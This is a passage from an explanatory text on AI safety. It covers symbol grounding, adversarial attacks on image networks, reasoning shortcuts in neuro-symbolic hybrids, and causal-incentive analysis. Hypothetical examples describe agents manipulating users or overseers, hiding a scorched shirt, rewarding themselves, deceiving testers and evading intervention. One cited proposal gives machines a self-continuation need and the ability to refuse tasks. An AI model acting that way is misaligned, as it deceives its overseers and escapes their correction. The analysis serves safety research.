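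Grounding is the link between a symbol and the thing it stands for. Zhang and colleagues write in their 2020 paper, also published in English as *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (2023), that the symbols in a program have only "parasitic" meaning, which the programmer assigns from outside and the machine has no access to. A person's concept of a dog has "intrinsic" meaning, which comes mostly from the senses and from acting in the world. A program can deduce from "dogs have legs" and "Rex is a dog" that Rex has legs, but still be unable to find a leg in a photograph.

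Deep learning ought to supply the missing link, but in their view the networks of 2020 did not. Their example is VGG-16, an image-recognition network. One of its units responded most strongly to a small patch of a bird's head, and the network used that patch as its main evidence for "bird". When doctored pictures of people, beer bottles and horses contained a similar patch, the unit responded just as strongly and the network classified them as birds.

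### Two designs for third-generation AI

Zhang and colleagues propose two ways to join knowledge to perception. One is the dual-space model, which keeps them in separate spaces. The first space holds learned features, which are long lists of numbers computed from images or sound. The second holds symbols, such as "dog" and "leg", and the rules that connect them. Perception has to turn features into symbols, guided by knowledge.

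For the symbol side, they cite Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson converted text equivalent to 200 million printed pages into a structured form, mostly automatically, and used up to a hundred methods of reasoning to find and score candidate answers. This process was very different from a programmer writing down facts about shirts. A person could look up the evidence for any one answer, but nobody could have checked all the knowledge beforehand.

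The link between the two spaces was much less developed. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues report, researchers trained a six-layer network on pictures of people, cars, elephants and birds against simple backgrounds, and forced it to use few units at a time. Some output units came to respond to the outline of a whole face or a whole car. The network still could not separate a whole from its parts, and Zhang and colleagues say much work remains before such features amount to symbols. They also think a machine can't learn concepts such as "eating" from pictures alone and would have to learn them by acting. They say they can't be sure whether the meanings a machine learns this way would match human ones.

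The single-space model does everything inside a neural network. Engineers turn words into lists of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists, and the network processes them together with the features from images. This makes good use of computing power, but the conversion loses much of the words' meaning, and the network remains hard to interpret. One of the group's remedies is to change what training rewards. Training normally lowers a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the network does its task. They add a second term:

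loss = task loss + λ · L_I(φ(x), s)

Here φ(x) stands for the features that the network computes from an input x, and s for topics that people can understand, taken from text that accompanies the image or video. L_I is the interpretability term, which should be small when the features fit the topics, and λ sets how much that fit matters compared with doing the task well. If λ is zero, the features don't have to fit the topics, and if it is very large, they will fit but the network may do its task badly. Even a good balance only ties features to topics on the training data. The network can still base a decision on something else, or attach a feature to the wrong thing in a new scene.

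The group tried the single-space approach on multiple-choice questions about a diagram and an accompanying text, such as how many types of layer lie beneath the continental crust. It did only slightly better than random guessing. Large models now answer such questions routinely, mostly because of more data and computing power. Zhang and colleagues recommended pursuing both designs at once, since too little is known about the brain to rely on the brain-inspired one and nobody could say how far deep learning could be improved.

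### Ten small steps from a mountain to a dog

Researchers added faint noise to a photograph of the Alps, and a network then classified it as a dog. This is their main evidence that deep learning is fragile. To make the picture, they worked out for each pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the network's error, and shifted every pixel a tiny amount in that direction. They then repeated this on the altered picture, carrying over some of the direction of earlier steps. Ten rounds were enough to change the network's answer to "dog".

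The network was Inception v3, which dates from 2015, so the result is about an older kind of image recognition. Zhang and colleagues had already built defences against such attacks. One cleaned up the image before it reached the network, and won a defence contest in 2017. Another combined several networks and trained them to differ in their wrong answers, which makes it harder to fool them all. But they concede that most defences rest on trial and error and that later attacks soon broke many of them.

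A year later, defending against such attacks still reduced accuracy on ordinary images. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers include attacked images in the training data. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, tested it on traffic signs that an attacker had physically altered. An ordinary network recognized every clean sign but only 5 percent of the altered ones. With fairly strong adversarial training, it recognized 87.5 percent of clean signs and 50 percent of altered ones, but with the strongest training those figures fell to 62.5 and 32.5 percent. These results don't measure how often such attacks succeed against the large models of late 2026, but they bear directly on any hybrid whose rules depend on an image network of this type.

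### What the shape of a stop sign adds

Gürel and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence that written knowledge makes a system more robust. They kept the network that recognizes signs, added several weaker detectors for a sign's shape and what is printed on it, and connected them all with rules such as "a stop sign is an octagon". If the main network reports a stop sign but the shape detector finds a rectangle, the rule counts against the report. The system learns a weight for each detector and each rule, adds up the evidence, and picks the most probable sign.

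With this addition, the ordinary network's accuracy on physically altered stop signs rose from 5 to 87.5 percent, and it still recognized every clean sign. Every clean and attacked score in this test is a multiple of 2.5 percent, which suggests that the test used about 40 images, so differences of a few points mean little. In a larger test, where the attacker could change all pixels slightly, accuracy rose from 67 to 85 percent under a weak attack and from 4 to 26 percent under the strongest. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one point.

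The rules' advantage over other defences is smaller than the headline figure. Gürel and colleagues trained one network to cope with covered-up patches of a sign. Without rules, it recognized 90 percent of the altered stop signs, slightly more than the ordinary network did with rules. Adding the rules raised its score to 100 percent, so knowledge helped the best defence as well as the worst.

They also prove why more detectors should help. In a simplified case, the main network is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, and there are *n* detectors whose evidence can support a given sign and *n* whose evidence can rule it out. Each gives its evidence with probability α when it should and with probability ε when it shouldn't. The system's accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, is then at least

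1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²).

If α is 0.8 and ε is 0.2, one detector of each kind guarantees only 51 percent, but five of each guarantee 97 percent. The proof assumes that, among attacked images of the same sign, the detectors make mistakes independently of one another. An attacker would try to break that assumption, for instance with a poster that hides both the sign's edge and its lettering.

In the tests where the attacker knew the inner workings, the attack targeted only the main network. The researchers also attacked the whole system, but through a copy they trained to imitate it. An attacker who fully understood the detectors and the rules might do better. The detectors worked because people had labeled which signs were octagons in the training data, so each word in the rules already referred to something in the world before anyone combined them. Many hybrid systems have to learn those meanings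 from the rules themselves, and the more serious failure occurs there.

### A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights

Labelling every pedestrian and every traffic light in a large set of videos is expensive. It's much cheaper to record what a human driver did. Suppose engineers have dashcam images, each marked "stop" or "go", and they know the rule the drivers were following, which was to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. They build a hybrid in two parts. A neural network estimates from the image the probability *p* of a pedestrian and the probability *r* of a red light, and a layer of logic applies the rule. If the two estimates are independent, the probability that the car should stop is

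P(stop) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

For an image of a red light on a nearly empty street, the network might give *r* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2. The probability of stopping is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.92. If the network swaps the two concepts and gives *r* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.9, the probability is still 0.92. The driver stopped, so both versions score the same, and training does not favor the correct one.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analyze this failure, which they call a reasoning shortcut. The system gets the right answers, and obeys the rules, with concepts that don't mean what their names suggest. In their example, engineers later reuse the trained network in an autonomous ambulance, with a new rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. If the network has swapped the two concepts, this happens:

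| On the road | What the network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go (right) | Go (right) |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop (right) | Stop (wrong) |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop (right) | Go (wrong) |
| Both | Both | Stop (right) | Stop (right) |

The car would pass any test of the ordinary rule, however many images it used, but the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. Both rules are correct and readable, and the person who added the second could have read the first very carefully without finding anything wrong.

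The car's explanation is wrong too. If it stopped for a pedestrian on a green light, its log would give a red light as the reason. The last section credited explicit systems with logs that record what actually happened. This log correctly records that the rule about red lights ran, but the light was not red. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that mathematical proofs have the same problem. Engineers might validly prove that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is active, but that would not prove that it stops for pedestrians.

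This is possible even with just the four kinds of scene in the table. The rule gives "stop" for three of them, so the network can report each of those as any of the three and still arrive at "stop", while it has to report an empty road as empty. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of translating scenes into reports that all score perfectly. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. More driving videos don't reduce the number, because the calculation already assumes that the training data includes every kind of scene. The number of possible translations grows doubly exponentially with the number of concepts.

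Shortcuts would disappear if each combination of concepts led to a different answer. For the car, this would mean recording "stopped for a person", "stopped for a light" and "stopped for both" as separate labels, which amounts to labelling the concepts.

### How often networks take the shortcut

Training won't necessarily find a shortcut just because one exists. A network might learn the right concepts instead, perhaps because they are easier to pick out. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 with three common types of hybrid and two small tasks. One task was to determine whether the number of ones among three bits was odd or even, and the other was to add two handwritten digits. The training data contained every possible combination. For each type and task, they trained systems until they had 30 that performed almost perfectly, then checked the concepts those systems had learned.

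All of the systems took a shortcut on the task with bits, and 82.9, 96.7 or 100 percent did on the addition task, depending on the type. When the researchers changed the design so that the network had to process each digit or bit separately, the rate fell to zero in every case. This simple change works only if the input comes in separate pieces, which a street scene doesn't unless someone first marks where each object is.

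Separate processing also stopped being enough when the data had gaps. In another version of the addition task, the training set had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The systems could then exchange the meanings of odd and even digits and still get the training sums right. Their scores for sums ranged from 85 to 99 out of 100, and their scores for recognizing the digits were below 1. (These are F1 scores, which fall both when a system misses cases and when it raises false alarms.)

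The most relevant experiment used real dashcam images with 21 concepts, such as "road clear" and "obstacle", and four possible actions. The hybrids guaranteed that their outputs obeyed safety rules, so they never combined "stop" with "move forward", for example.

| System | Score for actions | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, trained on actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Same, with pressure to spread its guesses over all concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
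| Rules, trained on actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Learned concepts, no logical rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Someone who chose a system by how well it drives would pick one of the first two, whose concepts are the worst. Adding concept labels improved the concepts by 21 points but made the actions slightly worse. A system without the rules did about as well on actions, though it lacked the same guarantee.

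These are research benchmarks, and the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues acknowledges that it is hard to say how common shortcuts are in real applications. But *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that they can occur in any hybrid whose rules allow the right answer to follow from the wrong concepts, if training doesn't measure the quality of those concepts.

### Remedies and what they cost

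The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, which for 21 yes-or-no concepts could mean about two million labels. A few labelled examples may be enough if the network has to classify similar images alike. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) have the network turn each image into a point in a space, and use the labelled examples of each concept to fix a central point for it, called a prototype. The network then classifies a new image by the nearest prototype. This makes it harder for the network to mistake a pedestrian for a red light, because the image of the pedestrian would have to land close to the labelled red lights.

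With one labelled example per concept, the concept score of a standard hybrid rose from 4 to 96 percent on a version of the odd-and-even addition task, and from 25 to 94 percent on a logic puzzle. These gains depend on concepts that form clear clusters, as handwritten digits do. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report that their method also improves concepts on the dashcam images. However, the overview lists four remedies tried on that task, including concept labels and prototypes, and none removed all the shortcuts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) adds that the earlier prototype methods need an expert to design a training loss by hand for each new task.

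Another approach is to make the rules stricter. If engineers add the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once, a network that reports pedestrians as red lights will break the rule whenever a pedestrian crosses in view of a green light. Training on two tasks together has a similar effect. In one experiment, systems trained only to predict the sum of two digits had concept scores near zero, but systems trained to predict both the sum and the product scored between 98 and 100. It is hard to know which rule or task to add, and for ordinary addition there is no extra rule to write because the rule is already complete.

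Researchers now have tools to check in advance whether a set of rules leaves room for shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, like the one between "pedestrian" and "red light". It presents a method that searches for all of them and another that adds rules until none remain. It also warns that even when the rules distinguish between concepts, symmetries that are harder to spot than a simple swap can remain, such as cycles in which A is mistaken for B, B for C and C for A. A cruder check, which needs no analysis of the rules, is to train the same system several times and compare the concepts each copy learns. If the copies make the same stopping decisions but detect pedestrians in different places, at least some of them have learned a shortcut. Matching concepts are weaker evidence that there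 is no shortcut, since the copies may all have learned the same one.

An explicit design is easier to test here than a large model because it has a place labelled "pedestrian", so a tester can show it a thousand labelled photographs and count the mistakes. In an ordinary neural network, the tester would first have to find out whether anything inside corresponds to pedestrians. Shortcuts in a hybrid are therefore easier to detect once people look for them, but they are also easier to overlook, because engineers tend to assume that a symbol represents what it is named after.

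### Hybrids that contain large models

Since labels are expensive, some researchers now use large general-purpose models to produce them. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues consider this a possible source of concept labels but warn that it can add many errors, because even these models get basic concepts wrong. For example, a household robot might have a written rule never to put an animal in the washing machine. If a large model mislabelled some curled-up kittens as jumpers in the training photographs, the robot's own network would probably learn to do the same. The rule would still be readable, but what the robot counted as an animal would depend on the large model's labels.

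This makes the contrast between knowledge-driven designs and large models less sharp than Zhu Songchun suggests. The single-space version of third-generation AI has no separate store of symbols when it runs. It is a neural network trained using knowledge, a description that would fit a large model with an added interpretability term equally well. Tong Tong combines symbolic logic with neural networks, so her safety depends partly on which component decides what counts as a person or a cup. This may hardly matter in a simulated town, where the simulator could supply the identity of each object, but a real kitchen has no such record.

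A hybrid inherits the weaknesses of its perception network, including its vulnerability to attack, and can add a mismatch between names and meanings that a network without named concepts doesn't have. The rules can guarantee only that the hybrid's output is consistent with the network's classifications, which is useful if those classifications are accurate. For keeping control of a machine, the most important classifications may be those about people. A robot with the rule "stop when the owner says so" needs a network that recognizes the owner, detects the order over the noise of a washing machine, and distinguishes it from the sound of a television.

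## What causal models add to safety

A robot that recognizes everything in front of it can still misjudge the effects of its own actions. This often happens because the robot has learned which things occur together and treats those correlations as causal relationships, whereas a causal model distinguishes the two.

### Seeing umbrellas and removing them

Imagine a city where it rains on half of all days. On rainy days, people have umbrellas out with probability 0.9 and the streets are wet with probability 0.8, since some rain is too light to soak the ground. On other days, umbrellas are out with probability 0.1, against the sun, and the streets are wet with probability 0.2, from cleaning trucks. Umbrellas have no effect on the streets. Over 100 typical days, this happens:

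| Weather and umbrellas | Days | Days with wet streets |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, umbrellas out | 45 | 36 |
| Rain, no umbrellas | 5 | 4 |
| No rain, umbrellas out | 5 | 1 |
| No rain, no umbrellas | 45 | 9 |

The streets are wet on 37 of the 50 days when umbrellas are out, so someone who sees umbrellas should expect wet streets with probability 0.74. On the 50 days without umbrellas, the streets are wet 13 times, a probability of 0.26.

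If the city confiscates every umbrella, it still rains on 50 days out of 100. Rain wets the streets on 40 of those days, and the trucks wet them on 10 of the days without rain, so the probability of wet streets is 0.5. The probability is the same if officials put out umbrellas every morning, because neither measure changes the weather.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use the standard notation for this difference. P(wet | umbrellas) is the probability of wet streets when someone sees umbrellas, and P(wet | do(umbrellas)) is the probability when someone puts them out. To calculate the effect of an action, they drop the link that normally determines the umbrellas and keep the rest of the model:

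P(wet | do(no umbrellas)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

An agent that has to keep the streets dry and confuses the two probabilities would expect confiscating umbrellas to cut wet days from 50 percent to 26 percent. It would take everyone's umbrella, and the streets would be as wet as before. Watching the city for longer wouldn't correct the mistake, because the same table also fits a world in which umbrellas cause rain, where confiscation would work. The agent needs an experiment or prior knowledge to tell which world it is in. The hospital model that rated asthma patients as low risk had the same fault.

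### The crow at the crossing

In his essay *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, Zhu Songchun explains why he wants causal models by comparing a parrot with a crow. The parrot repeats what it hears, as he thinks data-driven chatbots do. Crows in Japan drop nuts on the road for cars to crack. In Zhu's telling, a crow works out that the lights stop the cars, applies this at a different crossing, and collects its nut while the traffic waits. It can't learn this through thousands of trials, because a mistake could kill it. Zhu contrasts the crow with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gets rewards for good results. He calls what such programs learn "brittle", because it can fail when an object moves slightly.

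The argument for causal models is mainly about ability, but it also bears on safety. A robot that can learn what its actions do only by trying them will break things while it learns, and it will make new mistakes whenever its surroundings change. A robot with a causal model can work out some consequences in advance. If its goal is to dry shirts faster, it can predict that opening a window will help and that the cat may get out. It will act on the second prediction only if its goals include keeping the cat safe.

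### Levers and a locked door

Zhu's group tested the claim about new situations with OpenLock, a virtual escape-room game with a door and seven levers. Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues gave it to 240 students (*Human Causal Transfer*, 2018). Players had 30 attempts to find every combination that opened the door, and each attempt allowed three moves, two on levers and one on the door. In "common cause" rooms, one lever unlocked several others, any of which unlocked the door. In "common effect" rooms, any of several levers unlocked one last lever, which unlocked the door. Some students played six rooms with three working levers, then one with four.

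The students improved from room to room. In the four-lever room, those who had practiced on the same causal structure needed fewer attempts than those who had practiced on the other one, so they had learned something more general than the positions of the levers. A reinforcement learner did much worse, even with 300 attempts per room and 100 passes through the practice rooms. When it trained only on four-lever rooms, it found fewer solutions as training went on.

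The group then built a causal learner. *Decomposing Human Causal Learning* (Edmonds, Qi et al., 2019) describes the first version, which needed more attempts than people but improved in a similar way. A later version, described in *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Ma et al., 2019), performed much like the students under the same conditions, with 30 attempts per room and each room seen only once.

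The learner combines two kinds of knowledge. It learns which features predict whether a lever will move, and soon distinguishes the gray levers that move from the white ones that don't. It also keeps a list of possible causal structures and gives more weight to those that worked in earlier rooms. When a sequence of moves has no effect, it rules out every hypothesis that contains that sequence. It then picks the move most likely to lead to an open door.

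For comparison, the researchers ran six reinforcement learning methods with 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through the rooms. Three of the methods learned to solve four-lever rooms from scratch. But practicing on three levers first helped only one method, in one condition, and made the later task harder in every other case.

These results support the claim that causal structure helps an agent generalize, but the designers gave the causal learner the idea that rooms share a structure, the full list of hypotheses, and the assumption that a move that fails once will always fail in the same circumstances. A complete list is practical here because seven levers that each move two ways allow only 14 × 14 = 196 pairs of lever moves. It wouldn't be practical in a kitchen, and the researchers acknowledge that listing every hypothesis soon becomes impossible as problems grow. The 2018 reinforcement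 learner also had a disadvantage unrelated to causal reasoning, because it couldn't remember which solutions it had already found.

None of the OpenLock experiments measured safety. The researchers counted attempts and solutions. No lever did any harm, players had nothing to protect, and nobody told them to stop. Zhu has proposed keeping new agents in a "cage", but the game rewards players for getting out of a locked room quickly, so success at it is weak evidence of controllability.

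### Checking incentives on paper

The best support for the premise comes from work in which the designer, rather than the agent, has the causal model. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which a square stands for the agent's decision, circles for facts about the world, and a diamond for the agent's utility, the score it is trying to maximize. An arrow means that one thing directly influences another.

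Their main safety example is a program that picks posts for a user and gets a reward for each click. The posts influence the clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also influence the user's opinions, which influence later clicks. The diagram therefore contains this path:

posts → user's opinions → clicks

If angry users click more predictably than calm ones, the program can raise its score by making people angry, although nobody asked it to. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, because controlling the user's opinions is a means to a higher score. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive over something exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that thing to the utility. Without such a path, the agent can't gain by controlling it, whatever the numbers in the model are. A path shows only that the agent would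 gain under some numbers, which may not be the real ones.

The designer can then remove the path. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Making the user angry no longer raises the score, but showing interesting posts still does. The separate model must predict what the original user would click, because the incentive comes back if its training data already includes the effect of earlier posts.

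The same check applies to an agent's reward. Stuart Russell has suggested that an advanced system would try to manipulate its objective or its human overseer to obtain reward, and Everitt and colleagues point out that both are incentives of this kind. Suppose a laundry robot earns a point whenever its owner taps "well done" in an app. One path runs from the robot's actions through the owner's beliefs to the points, so the robot might earn points by hiding a scorched shirt. If the robot can reach the app over the home network, another path runs through the app, and the robot might award itself points. The designer can find both problems before building the robot.

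But the designer has to know about the network. If the diagram leaves out the arrow from the robot to the app, the check will pass and the robot can still cheat. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the need to know the causal relations in advance is a limitation. They add that many of these relations follow from the designer's choices, such as what the agent observes and what it gets points for. Relations that change over time are hard to draw.

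The analysis also covers only a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. It describes an agent that maximizes its score perfectly, and it doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It also leaves out side effects. The redesigned program has no incentive to make users angry, but the posts it picks might still do so by accident.

The method works for any kind of agent, and the program that picks posts could well be a neural network. So it supports using causal models in safety work without favoring knowledge-driven agents over large models. Knowledge-driven designs do have one advantage here, which is that the designer can read the written value function to see what belongs in the diamond. With a large model, the designer knows what training rewarded, but the model may have learned to pursue something else.

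### Whether large models understand causes

Zhu says that large models can't reason causally, but a study he co-wrote gives a more mixed picture. In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had four large models play OpenLock through text, with no training for the game. They also gave each model the solutions to another room with the same structure, to see whether they helped. The figures for people come from the 2018 experiment.

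| Player | Common-cause rooms solved | Common-effect rooms solved | Average attempts | Average attempts with earlier experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 65% | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 66.7% | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 67.7% | 86.7% | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 86.2% | 19.4 | 17.3 |

All four models did at least as well as people at figuring out how a new room works, and Gemini needed fewer than half as many attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such models lack causal reasoning altogether.

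But people gained more from experience. Their average fell by a third, and among the models only Gemini's improvement was statistically clear. People found even the first solution faster in a new room, whereas Gemini and DeepSeek improved only after finding one solution themselves. After that, Gemini needed 1.1 attempts on average to find the next, down from 3.3. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models' causal knowledge stays tied to a particular setting, and that the gap with people is a difference in kind that scale can't close.

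The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The students had played six rooms, while each model got a few lines of text about one room. The students could learn from those six rooms that white levers never move, which speeds up the search for a first solution but has nothing to do with causal structure. Gemini also had less room to improve, because without help it found its first solution in 4.8 attempts, slightly fewer than the 5.0 that people needed after practice. Newer models had overtaken the four tested by late 2026, so the experiment can't show what further scaling will do.

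GPT-5.2 did worse when it had to play from images alone, solving 38.7 percent of common-cause rooms and 10.3 percent of common-effect rooms, while Gemini still solved them all. The image results matter more for a household robot, but they vary too much between models to support a general claim about large models.

### Why a capable agent must have learned causes

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of those surroundings. The result holds regardless of the agent's design or training.

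The umbrella city shows roughly how such a proof can work. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to put up a "slippery street" sign. It gains a point if the street is wet and loses one if it is dry, so it should put up the sign whenever the street is more likely to be wet. Now suppose researchers make it rain every day and dry the street on a share *p* of days. The street is then wet with probability 0.8 × (1 − *p*), which drops below one half when *p* passes 0.375. An agent that always decides well must stop putting up the sign at exactly that point. Someone who sees only the value of *p* at which the agent stops can calculate the probability that rain wets the street: 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

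Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all environments, enough tests of this kind recover the causal graph of everything that affects the agent's score, along with its probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss weak causal links.

Richens and Everitt's theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in its environment, including ones it can't observe, and in the version they analyze, it knows which change has occurred. Its decision also can't affect the part of the world that determines its score, which rules out most of what people want agents for. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that act on the world.

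*General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent that reliably reaches a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts the results of its actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to settings that are random or only partly visible. An agent that is good only at one-step goals doesn't need such a model, because it only has to know which action is more likely to work, not how likely. The exact probabilities become important only in longer plans.

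This does not prove that any current large model has a good causal model, because nobody has shown that one adapts as well as the theorems require. An agent that adapts to fewer changes would probably have learned only part of the model, which seems to fit the OpenLock results. More direct evidence comes from an experiment described by Richens and Everitt, in which researchers trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data.

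The theorems weaken the contrast Zhu draws. If large models never learn causes, they will remain poor at adapting and planning, and so less capable of escaping control. If they do become general agents, they will have learned causal models without anyone programming them in.

### Having a model and being able to read it

People use "world model" for many things, from video generators to simulators. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, can count as implicitly containing a world model. The theorems are about models in this broad sense. The agent's behavior contains the information, but inspecting the agent's internals won't necessarily reveal a diagram.

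A person can look up which structures the causal learner in OpenLock rates as likely and which it has ruled out. This clearly helps a designer who wants to know what an agent predicts will happen, as long as the list of structures stays short and its symbols mean what they appear to mean.

Richens and Everitt argue that people could also extract a readable model from a robust agent through tests like those in the sign example, which they see as a possible answer to black-box systems. *General agents contain world models* similarly suggests using recovered models to debug agents. So far, Richens and Everitt have tried extraction on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables each. A real agent would require vastly more tests. The procedure also depends on the agent's choices being genuine, so an agent that recognized the tests and had reason to mislead the testers could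 give them a false model.

### Why the benefit depends on the agent's goals

Edmonds and colleagues recommend causal knowledge partly because it is "invariant to extrinsic rewards", so an agent can use the same knowledge for many tasks. Richens and Everitt prove a strong version of this, showing that an accurate causal model of an environment is enough to find the best decisions for any objective defined on it. An agent could therefore use the same model to keep a street dry or to flood it.

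A causal model of people can also serve good or bad goals. Zhu's essay says that human-level AI must be able to reason about other people's thoughts, intentions and values. A robot with that ability can predict that a scorched shirt would upset its owner. If its goal is for the owner to have good clothes, it will turn down the iron. If its goal is only to get a "well done" in the app, it will put the shirt where the owner doesn't look. In both cases it needs to know how the shirt affects what the owner believes. The same understanding would also let it predict which actions are likely to make the owner intervene, and work out how to avoid that intervention.

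An agent can learn to manipulate people without understanding them. The program that picks posts might learn to provoke anger through trial and error, since the incentive exists whether or not the program has a model of it. But an overseer can notice the clumsy attempts along the way. An agent with a good causal model may succeed on its first try in an unfamiliar situation, an ability Zhu admires in crows.

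Keeping an agent ignorant of causes and people would be a poor remedy. An agent that doesn't know what people believe can't take care to avoid misleading them, and one that can't predict harm can avoid it only by luck. Researchers have used causal models to define harm, deception and manipulation precisely, and safety methods that rely on these definitions need a causal model of the situation.

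## How values are built in, and what they leave out

An agent that understands causes can use that understanding for any goal, so the safety of Zhu Songchun's design depends on the agent's goals. Zhu holds that trust in a machine depends on its values as well as its ability, and in a passage Hannas and colleagues translate, he says large models lack human emotions and values. His agents are supposed to find their own tasks, so they need a way to choose among them, and Zhu proposes that they rank possible tasks by their values.

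A laundry robot illustrates why someone might want to build values into an agent. Suppose the owner forbids the robot to use the tumble dryer after ten at night. If the robot values dry shirts but not quiet, it may start the dryer at 9:59, or use the washing machine's loudest spin, which nobody has forbidden. If its value function penalizes noise at night, the owner doesn't have to think of every noisy machine in the house.

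### How a value function picks an action

To choose an action, the agent takes the probability of each outcome from its causal model and multiplies it by the score that the value function gives that outcome. It adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total:

score of action *a* = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* | do(*a*)) × V(*o*)

Suppose drying a shirt earns 10 points and shrinking it loses 50. The dryer will certainly dry the shirt, but it has a 10 percent chance of shrinking it. The washing line never shrinks anything, but because of the rain, the shirt has only a 70 percent chance of being dry by evening.

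- Dryer: 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5
- Washing line: 0.7 × 10 = 7

The robot hangs the shirt outside. If the designer had set the penalty for shrinking at 20, the dryer would have scored 8 and the robot would have chosen it. Anyone who can read the formula can see which number determined the choice and change it. Such an agent also can't announce one set of values and act on another, if the formula on display is the one the planner uses.

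### Preset needs

Outside Zhu's and Zhang Bo's groups, Zeng, Chen and Chen (2023) make a much bolder claim, promising "safety far exceeding that of current AI systems" in *A Preliminary Exploration of the Capability Boundaries of Large AI Models*. They posted the paper in April 2023 on ChinaXiv, a Chinese preprint server, and listed their affiliations as the library of Tsinghua University, a Beijing company and a high school attached to Tsinghua.

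They argue that an AI with a single goal will pursue it by any means, so people should give a machine several innate needs, such as morality, respect for the law and human approval, and let it balance them. They think this is impossible with a large model, because people can't read its knowledge and so can't write needs into it. Their design would keep its knowledge in a readable database, and people would enter a small core of benefits and harms before the machine started to learn.

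The preprint contains no experiment and refers to the group's own patents for the technical details, so only its argument supports the words "far exceeding", and that argument has a flaw. A machine with five needs still has to choose between actions. If it chooses by adding up the weighted needs, it is again maximizing a single score, and anything missing from the list of needs has no weight in that score.

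Some of the needs on the list, such as the machine's own continued operation, are also odd choices for a safe machine. Zeng and colleagues describe the result as a child that is selfish but wants recognition from people. It would carry out tasks people gave it as a by-product of meeting its own needs, and it could refuse a task. The researchers expect such machines to program themselves and evolve into superintelligence, which makes the lack of any test more serious.

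### Three scouts and four goals

Zhu's group has run an experiment on values, reported in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022). Students commanded three robot scouts in a computer game. The scouts had to find a safe path across an unknown 20-by-20-tile map, from a base in one corner to a destination in the opposite corner. On the way they could pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that might be bombs, exploring the map and collecting gold bricks.

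Each player received a value function of four percentages that added up to 100. The researchers used seven value functions. Four had one dominant goal, two had two goals tied for first, and one gave weight to every goal except gold. The scouts didn't know the percentages and had to work them out.

In every round, each scout proposed a route and the player accepted or rejected it. A scout followed an accepted route as far as it could. After a rejection, it updated its estimate of the player's values, planned a new route and set off without asking again. Yuan and colleagues chose this rule so that players couldn't steer the scouts by rejecting one route after another.

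The scouts began with a weight of 25 percent for each goal. They simulated how far each plan would advance each goal, multiplied those scores by the weights, and picked the plan with the highest total. Suppose a scout proposes a detour to pick up gold. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detour scores 0.2 for time and 0.8 for gold, and the direct route scores 0.8 for time and 0.2 for gold. Both score 0.5 on the other two goals. With equal weights, each route totals 0.5, so the scouts consider the player equally likely to accept or reject the detour. If the player rejects it, the weight on time goes up and the weight on gold goes down. Once those weights reach 40 and 10 percent, the direct route totals 0.59 and the detour 0.41.

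The scouts also assumed that the player was trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of "accept" and "reject". The scouts calculated how each combination would change their estimate of the weights, and took the player's choice as evidence that the true weights were closer to the resulting estimate than to the estimates the other combinations would have produced. This let them learn more from each reply, but it works only if the player is cooperative.

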